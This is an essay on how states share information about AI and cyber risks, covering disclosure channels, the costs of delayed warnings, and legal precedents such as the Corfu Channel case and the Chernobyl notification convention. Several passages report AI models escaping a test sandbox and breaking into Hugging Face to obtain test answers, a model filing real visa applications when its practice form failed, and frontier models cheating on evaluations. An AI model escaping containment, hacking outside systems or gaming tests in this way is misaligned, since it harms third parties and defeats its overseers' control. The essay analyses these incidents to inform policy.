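# Sharing information about AI and digital risks among states: what should be disclosed, and to whom

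## What states know about AI and digital risks, and how they learn it

Governments sometimes learn of a danger in an AI model or other digital system before anyone abroad does. For example, a model may have broken into outside computers, or someone may have found a flaw in software used in many countries. States have long-standing duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but for AI they have declarations and a handful of agreements, most of them only months old. Several governments and many researchers now want states to share such information promptly and routinely.

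Governments are rarely the first to learn about AI risks, because a small number of companies build the most advanced models, test them and watch how people use them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, notes that companies have the most direct knowledge of a model's development, testing and release. Outsiders who have only a company's word cannot easily tell whether its safeguards are in place. Most of the information therefore starts inside a company and goes first to the government of the company's home country. It reaches other states only if the company discloses it and that government passes it on.

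### Models, tests and institutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the boundary moves as the technology improves, Qiao and colleagues set no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators have sometimes preferred a numerical threshold. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing power used to train a model and only indirectly what the model can do.

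Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers inside it, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and the developer cannot recall it afterward. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Someone who steals a copy of the weights can use the model without that supervision.

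An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give the model a series of hacking exercises, or look for requests that get past its safeguards. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and often afterwards. The results can be the earliest sign of a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm. In most cases the developer's own staff see the results first.

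Governments have begun to test advanced AI models themselves through AI safety or security institutes, which also study the models' risks. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a report that drew on its research into more than 30 frontier systems. Canada has an AI Safety Institute, and the equivalent body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bodies from several countries also run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Until December 2025 its name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

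An institute gives its government a second opinion on a model, though it still depends on developers for access. Kolt and colleagues record that some developers promised the UK government early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. Through such access, a developer based outside Britain would share information directly with a foreign state, without going through its home government. This option is limited to the few states with an institute that developers find worth giving access to.

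### Which risks, and what there is to tell

The digital risks at issue fall into two groups, which AI has linked. The first is the failure and misuse of AI systems themselves. The second is cyberattacks and the flaws in software and cryptography that make them possible. These flaws existed long before AI could find them, but AI now makes them much easier to find. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. National leaders had already linked the two groups of risk in September, when recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities prompted the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control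 of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Information about these risks comes in three main kinds:

- **Incidents.** An incident is an event in which an AI or other digital system causes serious harm, or escapes its developer's or operator's control. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm, or that someone stopped in time.
- **Vulnerabilities.** A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or cryptography that an attacker could use. It can exist for decades before anyone notices it.
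- **Dangerous capabilities.** Evidence of these comes mostly from evaluations, and it may exist before anyone has used the capability to do harm.

Documents define AI incidents differently, and the differences matter once a duty to report depends on them. Qiao and colleagues define an incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A model that got out of its test environment but did no harm would count as an incident under the wider definition above, because it escaped control, but not under theirs.

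A single discovery can belong to more than one kind. The cryptographic weaknesses are vulnerabilities, and the unreleased models' ability to find them is a dangerous capability. A government that warns others about the weaknesses will find it hard to keep quiet about the capability, since the recipients will want to know who found the weaknesses and how.

### Two steps, and three words for them

Suppose intruders copy the weights of a frontier model from a company in country A. Some weeks later, criminals in country B use the copy to break into hospital computer systems. The company knows about the theft. The hospitals know about the break-ins but not what tool the attackers used or where it came from. For country B to connect the break-ins to the theft, the company must first tell the government of A, which must then tell the government of B.

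The first step fails if the company does not notice the theft, or keeps quiet about it to protect its reputation. The second fails if A's government wants to finish its investigation first, or regards B as a rival it has no obligation to inform. Even when both steps work, each takes time, and B learns only what the company chose to tell A's officials and they chose to pass on.

People who write about this subject use "information sharing", "notification" and "disclosure" almost interchangeably, but the three words pick out different things.

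Information sharing is the general term for passing risk-related information between states, routinely or in an emergency. For example, the AI institutes of states A and B share information when they hold a monthly call about the methods thieves use against AI companies, even if there were no thefts that month.

A notification is a message about a specific event, sent to a named recipient because the event meets an agreed trigger. Suppose states A and B have agreed to tell each other of any theft of frontier model weights. The theft is then the trigger, and A's message to B's cybersecurity agency is a notification. A need not know who the thieves are before sending it. Without an agreement, A could still send the same message, but it would be doing B a favour and could choose when to send it.

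Disclosure means revealing to one recipient, or to the public, something that the holder could have kept secret. A's notification is therefore also a disclosure, but only to B. If the company issues a press statement about the theft, it discloses the theft to the public, but this isn't notification, because no official in B has any particular duty to read the statement. The monthly call may involve no disclosure if the two institutes discuss only published cases.

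The cryptography findings show how far apart these acts can be in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to a single recipient, the US government, then consulted it closely on what to disclose more widely, and when. On 2 December the US government publicly referred to the discoveries and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods based on different mathematics. The companies released their own statement three days later. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies will not publish their methods. Anyone abroad who relied on the same mathematics had the same weakness all along. The companies said it posed no immediate threat to the public, so a delay of weeks may have done little harm. If attackers were already using a flaw, the same sequence could leave foreign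 hospitals and banks exposed while officials in one country settled the wording of a public statement.

### How well the two steps work

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI, which gives some evidence of how many have arrangements for either step. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk. Only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which is roughly what the first step requires. The indicator closest to the second step combines cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for these. By contrast, more than half participated steadily in international mechanisms and work on common standards.

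The assessment behind these figures rests on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would miss confidential arrangements between intelligence services and excludes the agreements of the following autumn. It also gives every country the same weight, even though a country without a frontier developer has less to report, and a gap in one of the few countries that host several could leave the rest of the world uninformed.

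### Who might receive it

A government with information about an AI or digital risk might warn only a state already affected by an incident, all its own allies, or a rival. It might go through an international organisation or publish the information. Within the receiving state, the message might go to a cybersecurity agency, an AI institute, an intelligence service or a foreign ministry. These bodies differ greatly in what they can understand and keep secret.

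Kolt and colleagues proposed a scheme of this sort for the first step, disclosure by developers. Details of how a company trains its models, including current and upcoming training runs, would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Incidents, near misses, evaluation results and dangerous capabilities would go to government, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive such information only if it also contributed some. Government recipients would have to be independent, technically competent, able to protect sensitive information, and equipped with the authority and resources to act. The suitable bodies they give as examples are American and British. The same requirements make sense for a foreign government, though they would be harder to meet. A state with no technical institute of its own might be unable to use a detailed report even if it could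 keep it secure.

Close allies have gone furthest in agreeing on specific channels for sharing information. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and emerging risks. They are to share sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

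### From a request to developers to agreements between governments

The proposal began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by nearly sixty researchers that recommended AI developers share more information about incidents. The researchers saw that developers would hesitate, because a company that shares an incident gets the bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the case benefits. They suggested that a neutral third party could collect reports and remove the names, and they expected that experience might later inform government rules. A public AI Incident Database was just starting then. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports, according to Kolt and colleagues, but they covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, not near misses or vulnerabilities.

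Governments took up the subject in 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Britain and Canada announced their first partnership in May 2024, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. The pace picked up in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September the Finnish president's office published the call for control of frontier models. More than 20 leaders backed it, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it asked for mandatory testing and shared incident reporting. Five days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced that China and the United States had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The British and Canadian agreement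 followed in October.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. They committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and recognised the value of timely sharing between companies and governments, between governments, and between AI companies. They were more cautious about a cooperation mechanism, agreeing only that it would be valuable to explore whether one would help and what it might cover. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the government of the United States, where all three have their headquarters.

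## The argument for prompt sharing, premise by premise

The Paris signatories recognised the value of timely sharing without arguing for it. Written out in full, the main argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI and other digital systems cross borders within hours or days.
2. One state, or a company inside it, often knows of the danger before other states do.
3. Other states could reduce the harm if someone warned them.
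4. Without a warning, they would not find out in time.
5. Warning them prevents more harm than it causes.

If all five premises hold, a state that learns of such a danger should promptly tell the states it threatens. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a state has some reason to care about harm abroad. That reason may be moral. It may also be self-interest, because an attack that spreads abroad can come back, and a state that warns others may be warned in return.

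The premises must also hold for the same event. If the harms that spread fastest also leave nobody time to act, premises 1 and 3 can both be true in general without justifying a warning in any particular case.

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), applied the argument within one country. It proposed an early-warning system in which AI developers, US agencies and other companies would pass on news of dangerous capabilities through a clearinghouse. A domestic scheme can rely on a government that has authority over the companies and a duty to the people at risk, but a scheme between states cannot count on either.

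### Some digital harms cross borders fast

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began to spread through a known flaw in Microsoft's web server software, copying itself from one computer to the next. It infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, according to *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study by Moore, Shannon and colleagues on how to contain such outbreaks. The worm picked its targets at random from all internet addresses, so national borders did nothing to slow it. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 also crossed borders within hours.

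Attackers have since become quicker. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In 2022, a criminal group that had broken into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. On average, attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before the software's maker releases a fix.

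Most digital harm does not spread like a worm, though. A faulty scheduling tool in one hospital hurts that hospital's patients. Spies prefer to remain in the systems they break into, and the median intrusion in Mandiant's espionage cases went unnoticed for 122 days. Mandiant also found that ordinary human and organisational failures, not AI, still explained the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025. That finding predates July 2026, when AI models broke into another company's systems with no human directing them, but it is still a good reason not to treat every AI failure as an international emergency.

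The premise covers only some harms, but it is enough to support a duty limited to those harms. The argument gives no reason to notify other states of a local harm, however serious it is.

### One state often knows first

Developers hold most of the information, as Chatham House (2026) also observed, so the state that hosts them is often the first to learn of a danger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected and disrupted a spying campaign in which an AI agent carried out operations on its own. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank memo, described it as apparently the first publicly known case of its kind against well-defended targets. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were using its model.

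The July 2026 case was the opposite. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a way out, inferred that the test answers were probably stored at Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, and broke in to get them. The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

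OpenAI apparently did not know about the escape either. The available evidence suggests that it found out about a week later, from the victim's public notice, according to CNAS's think-tank commentary *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). Until then, OpenAI could not have given the US government a warning to pass on. Victims often do not know either. The organisation itself found the first evidence of the intrusion in only 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

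Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe a more common situation, in which nobody sees everything that happens. They also use the theft of model weights as an example, since the developer is unlikely to see the harm that follows. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and investigative journalists found them. It is therefore more accurate to assume that several states each have part of the information. This strengthens the case for sharing, but it also means that states have to share in both directions. In the earlier hospital example, country B has to report the break-ins to country A.

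### Other states could act on the warning

Organisations respond slowly even to warnings about attacks under way. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of security flaws that attackers are known to be using. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that some 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix had risen from 32 to 43 days.

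CNAS notes that information helps a government only if it has people who can assess it. Most states have no body dedicated to this work. CNAS puts the annual budget of the US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK AI Security Institute.

Two facts weaken this objection. First, a network operator can block the attacking traffic or disconnect a vulnerable machine before a fix is ready. Second, not every recipient has to act. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red on a map of the 2001 internet, with defenders who began filtering its traffic two hours after it appeared. When three-quarters of network operators, chosen at random, filtered traffic at their customers' borders, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 40 best-connected internet providers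 filtered it, the figure fell below 5%, because so much of everyone else's traffic passed through them. A warning to a few well-placed recipients can therefore protect people in countries that could not have acted on it themselves.

### They would not learn in time otherwise

Much of this information becomes public without any agreement between states. Hugging Face published its notice three days after the hacking stopped, and a diplomatic message would hardly have been faster. The public AI Incident Database's entry on the 2025 spying campaign draws on Anthropic's report. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website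 and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The White House has since said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

Yet *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The model filed its visa applications in May and August, and the public learned of the earliest ones about five months later. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although OpenAI did notify EU authorities. In a simulated AI crisis described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. States have also withheld information, most famously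 after Chernobyl and, by many accounts, in the first weeks of COVID-19.

Whether the public learns of an incident depends a good deal on whether it harmed an outsider. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, as explaining that companies face strong pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, while those contained within a company's own systems can stay hidden. One OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while". A duty to warn would therefore add little after a break-in with a public victim, but much more after a theft of model weights that nobody outside the company has noticed. It would also reveal contained incidents that threaten nobody abroad, though other states would not need to hear of those urgently.

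### Sharing prevents more harm than it causes

A warning can do damage, for instance by showing attackers where to look, and a later section discusses that risk. A more ordinary problem is that false alarms wear out the people who receive them.

Suppose a warning has a probability *p* of being correct, acting on a correct warning prevents harm worth *B*, and acting on any warning costs *C*. Acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. If a precaution costs €1 million and prevents €50 million of damage when the threat is real, it pays as long as more than one warning in fifty is correct. Recipients can therefore tolerate many false alarms, provided that staff treat the fiftieth warning as carefully as the first. If a run of false alarms leaves staff acting on only one warning in five, the next correct warning will prevent, on average, only a fifth of the harm it could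 have. The sender does not bear this loss, so it has little reason to hold back doubtful warnings.

The usual remedy is to separate urgent disclosures from routine ones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, treat routine information sharing, incident notification and joint review afterwards as different functions. Gomez and Machado would have a short list of events trigger an international alert immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: theft of model weights, loss of control by the developer, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All other events would first have to pass tests of severity and spread. They accept some false alarms for the listed events because it may be too late to intervene once there is proof.

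Whether sharing does more good than harm therefore depends on the kind of information. Thurnherr (2025) similarly concludes that the British and American AI institutes should share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case.

### What a day's delay costs

In a hypothetical example, an attack has 100 victims when state A discovers it, and the number doubles every 6 hours. After 24 hours, it has doubled four times and reached 1,600. If everyone could stop the attack as soon as they heard of it, A's waiting a day to tell them would lead to 1,500 additional victims.

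Moore and colleagues divide a defender's reaction time into detecting the attack, passing the information on, and putting a defence in place. Prompt notification shortens only the time spent passing the information on.

Real attacks run out of targets, so the ratio depends on how quickly recipients act. If an attack could grow without limit, a day's delay would mean sixteen times as many victims however slowly recipients acted. In the standard epidemic model, which Moore and colleagues apply to worms, the infected share *i* of all vulnerable machines grows at the rate β*i*(1 − *i*), where β measures how quickly an infected machine reaches others. Growth is exponential at first and slows as uninfected machines become scarce. The table applies this model to the example, assuming that 100,000 machines have the flaw and that all recipients finish acting at the same moment.

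| Time recipients take to act | Victims if A warns at once | Victims if A waits 24 hours | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,600 | × 16 |
| 1 day | 1,600 | 20,400 | × 13 |
| 2 days | 20,400 | 80,400 | × 4 |
| 3 days | 80,400 | 98,500 | × 1.2 |
| 4 days | 98,500 | 99,900 | × 1.01 |

Moderately slow recipients gain the most from prompt notification. Hearing a day earlier spares 60,000 machines if recipients need two days to act, because the attack is then spreading fastest, but only about 1,400 if they need four.

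The gain is also smaller when only some machines are protected. If half the machines get protection immediately and the rest get none, each infected machine finds half as many targets, and the doubling time rises from 6 hours to 12. After a day there are 400 victims instead of 1,600, and the attack is still growing.

Actual repair times are far longer than any in the table. After Code Red, most machines took sixteen days to get a fix. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion repair records and found that 35% of known-exploited flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% a year earlier. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells tools for managing such flaws, but Verizon used the same data in its report. A day's notice of an attack this fast would be almost useless if installing fixes were the only defence.

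Blocking traffic is quicker, but some attacks are too fast even for that. Moore and colleagues calculated that if a worm sent probes ten times as fast as Code Red, defenders would have to react within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%, even if every network took part. At a hundred times Code Red's speed, they would have about two minutes, which is too short for a message to pass from one government's duty officer to another's and then to network operators.

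The main argument is therefore strongest for attacks that unfold over days and for warnings sent before an attack starts. It supports notifying others of incidents that are still spreading, stolen weights, and vulnerabilities against which recipients have some defence. It also supports telling others about a dangerous capability when criminals or hostile states may soon have it too, because that gives defenders weeks rather than hours to prepare.

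### Keeping an accident from looking like an attack

A warning can also keep a government from retaliating for an accident that it mistakes for an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that one state could easily take another's technical failure, such as an unintended cyber action by an AI system, for deliberate hostility. Xiao, a deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell the difference before they retaliate.

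The Hugging Face case is a small example of this. The company first said that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting, according to the trade publication Cyber Daily. Five days later, OpenAI explained that the agent was its own. The delay had little effect because the victim was a company with no means of retaliation. A ministry in a rival state might have assumed that the attack was deliberate. Chinese officials, for example, could have linked it to reported American plans for AI-powered attacks on China's infrastructure, to which China had already objected, according to the OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026), an automated news summary.

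The best-known precedent is a false alarm on 25 January 1995, when the Russian military mistook a research rocket for an American Trident missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and he reportedly had ten minutes to decide. Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from their airspace. Accounts differ on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack. According to EUCOM, the US military's European command, the scientists had notified thirty countries in advance, including Russia, but nobody had told the Russian radar technicians. The case shows why warnings matter, and that a warning to a government is no use until it reaches the people who would raise the alarm.

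A rival's bare assurance that an incident was an accident deserves little weight, because an attacker would say the same. The message is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything and includes details the victim can check, such as the addresses the system is using and how to shut it out. A real attacker would be reluctant to provide early warning or such details, since they would spoil the attack.

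This argument supports disclosing only a few facts, and very quickly: that a state has lost control of a system, that the system is heading toward the recipient, and how to stop it. The recipient is the state most likely to misread the event, which will often be a rival. The duty applies even if the system has done no harm. The argument does not support sharing test results or unpatched vulnerabilities. Elmgren and Koh draw a similar boundary in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Their proposed channel would handle malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, but leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms.

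### Learning from pooled near misses

Sharing reports of near misses helps developers tell a pattern from bad luck. OpenAI's models broke into an outside company to find the answers to a test, and Anthropic's model went to a live government website when its practice form would not load. Each developer, seeing only its own case, could blame a quirk in its set-up. Together, the two cases suggest that a model under test will use real systems as a shortcut when the test environment gets in its way. Any other developer would want to know that before its next round of testing.

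Other industries have long collected such reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical fields and covers near misses. AI developers still learn these lessons in isolation and share them inconsistently, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). That field-wide agenda ranks better information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

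Finding such patterns may not require sharing between states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so one government could have compared their reports. Outside testers can also find patterns without anyone's incident reports. CNAS cites the evaluation group METR, which found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested had cheated or tried to.

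However, testers see only the behaviour their tests bring out, and only in models they can access. Chinese developers also build frontier models, and reports of their near misses do not reach Washington. Gomez and Machado conclude that spotting failures shared across developers requires common definitions, compatible formats and agreements to share the data. An international pool would add most if it included China, but China's participation would also be the hardest to arrange.

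People who favour pooling information disagree about whether reporting should be mandatory. GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, prefers voluntary channels for near misses and warns that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early signals. Its preference is unsurprising, since its members would bear the burden of a mandate, but the concern about overwhelming recipients with reports is legitimate.

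Near misses don't need to be reported urgently, which removes part of the dispute. States could exchange reports every few months, with company names removed, and lose very little. The learning argument thus supports wide sharing of near misses and finished investigations, but not *prompt* sharing. Urgent notices of every near miss would do harm by taking attention away from real emergencies.

### What is owed to states without frontier developers

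Most states host no frontier developer, but their citizens are still exposed to the risks. Criminals can use a stolen model to attack hospitals in a country that had no say in building it, earns nothing from it and cannot inspect it. Even the European Union is in a weak position. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) urges it to adopt a real-time monitoring strategy and depend less on American frontier models. Poorer countries are in a weaker position still. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, argues that a handful of leading countries should not keep AI governance to themselves, and that the Global South needs a place in it.

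The underlying principle is that whoever exposes others to a serious risk owes them at least the knowledge of it. They are entitled to that knowledge regardless of how the harms and benefits of delay compare. A patient has a right to a diagnosis even when there is no treatment, and a government told of a flaw it cannot patch in its hospitals' computers may still decide to keep paper records.

One could answer that states accept the risk when they let their companies and ministries buy these models, and that they can bargain for information as customers. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage over developers, which may work for France or Japan. It does little for a small state whose purchases no developer would miss, and nothing for people harmed by a model their government never bought. States without developers can still defend themselves to some extent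 with freely available models. By Xiao's account, Hugging Face contained the July intrusion with the help of an open-source Chinese model. But such a model is useful only to people who know they have something to defend against.

Fairness is a reason to tell many states about dangerous capabilities and test results, in summary form and preferably before a model's release. It is also a reason to tell states about any incident that affects their own people. It does not entitle anyone to working attack methods or model weights, because sharing those would add to the risk that the recipients already bear. Fairness also conflicts with the concern for security, because it requires telling many states, including some that would struggle to keep a secret, while the main argument needs only a few recipients who are well placed to act.

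## Duties to warn in nuclear, health and general international law

The law already gives some support to the principle that whoever exposes others to a serious risk must tell them about it. A duty to warn is a legal obligation on a state that knows of a danger to tell those at risk without waiting for them to ask. A workable rule has to specify what triggers the duty, who must be warned, how soon, and what the warning must contain. General international law has a loose version of such a rule, and the rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks are much more detailed, but none of them mentions AI.

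### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Forty-five sailors died and 42 were wounded. Minesweepers had cleared the channel in 1944 and checked it again in 1945, so the crews had reason to think it safe.

In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The Court never established who had laid them.

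The Court accepted circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines, because a victim cannot easily gather evidence inside another state's borders. Albania's control of its own waters was not enough to prove knowledge. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. Naval experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal lookout must have seen it happen. Albania had also protested about the British fleet's activity but never about the mines. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note on the judgment, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point.

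The Court gave three grounds for the duty: "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of shipping, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Only the second is specific to the sea. Albania denied knowing about the mines but did not dispute that it would have had to give a warning if it had known. The Court therefore did not need to decide how certain a state must be before it warns others, or how much it must tell them.

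### The 2001 articles on transboundary harm

Half a century later, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a fuller scheme in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". A chemical plant on a border river is a typical case. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster.

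A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that made proper efforts has not broken it even if an accident happens. Proper efforts include identifying the risks. While the activity continues, the states concerned must exchange relevant information in good time. In an emergency, the state where the activity takes place must notify the states at risk without delay, which the Commission takes to mean as soon as it learns of the emergency. A state that has received no information but has reasonable grounds for concern may ask for an explanation.

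Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. If this rule were applied to AI, a government could keep a model's training methods secret but would still have to tell other states that a model able to break into power-grid controls had escaped.

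The Commission calls this exception narrow. Its commentary applies the exception to the duties to notify before an activity starts, to exchange information during it and to inform the public, but leaves out the duty to notify in an emergency. The wording of article 14 does not limit the exception to those three duties, so a government could still try to invoke it in an emergency.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. The underlying duty to prevent environmental harm to other states has a firmer legal basis, because the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that it is part of international law.

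### Whether the general rules reach AI

The best argument that duties to warn cover AI and digital risks rests on the third ground in the Corfu judgment. Suppose officials in country A know that an AI agent running on servers there is breaking into hospitals in country B. If they do nothing, they are knowingly letting someone use A's territory to violate B's rights. It should not matter that nobody knows who started the agent, since nobody knew who had laid the mines in the Corfu case either.

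Some features of the 2001 articles also suit AI. The Commission chose not to list hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. It recognised that an activity can become hazardous later, when new knowledge reveals a weakness. That would fit a model whose hacking ability was discovered only after release. Under the articles, harm includes harm to people and property, and an attack that cuts power to a hospital can cause both.

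The main obstacle is the phrase "physical consequences". In the Commission's view, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war. By the same reasoning, they would not cover criminals' use of stolen model weights, even if patients died. A model that escapes by itself is more like the accidental explosion, though only data crosses the border. The wording remains an obstacle even though the Commission added it to exclude harm from monetary and social policy, which is very different from harm caused by a runaway hacking agent.

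The other obstacle is knowledge, because a government cannot see what is happening inside a company's data centre the way Albanian coastguards could see the minelayers from the shore. Even OpenAI apparently did not notice at first that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Under the Corfu judgment, the United States had no duty to warn anyone until it knew about the break-in. The due diligence standard in the 2001 articles is more demanding, and could require a government to make its developers report such events.

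States have also been reluctant to accept firm obligations of this kind for computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed only to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

On balance, general international law supports a narrow duty on states to warn the target of an attack they know is under way from their territory. It offers little support for a duty to share test results, near misses or news of a theft that has not yet led to harm.

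### Chernobyl, and the treaty that followed

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. On the afternoon of 27 April, the authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat without telling other governments. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish experts ruled that out, and the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, so Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation. At 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

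Earlier notice would have been useful because iodine tablets protect the thyroid best when people take them shortly before exposure or within hours of it. Poland began giving out iodine on 29 April, after its own monitoring stations had detected the radiation.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986).

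Article 1 covers accidents involving any nuclear reactor "wherever located", and other sites and activities such as fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. The duty to warn applies when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and the release has crossed a border or could cross one in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty can therefore arise before there is proof of harm abroad. However, the convention does not define a radiation level that counts as significant, so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement.

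Under article 2, the state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and every state that the accident affects or may affect. It may contact the other states directly or through the IAEA. Under article 4, the IAEA then informs its members and the other parties. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

The first notice need only give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. Article 5 lists what must follow promptly, including:

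- the facility involved and the assumed or established cause
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, as far as practicable
- weather conditions and the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned, and how the release is likely to develop.

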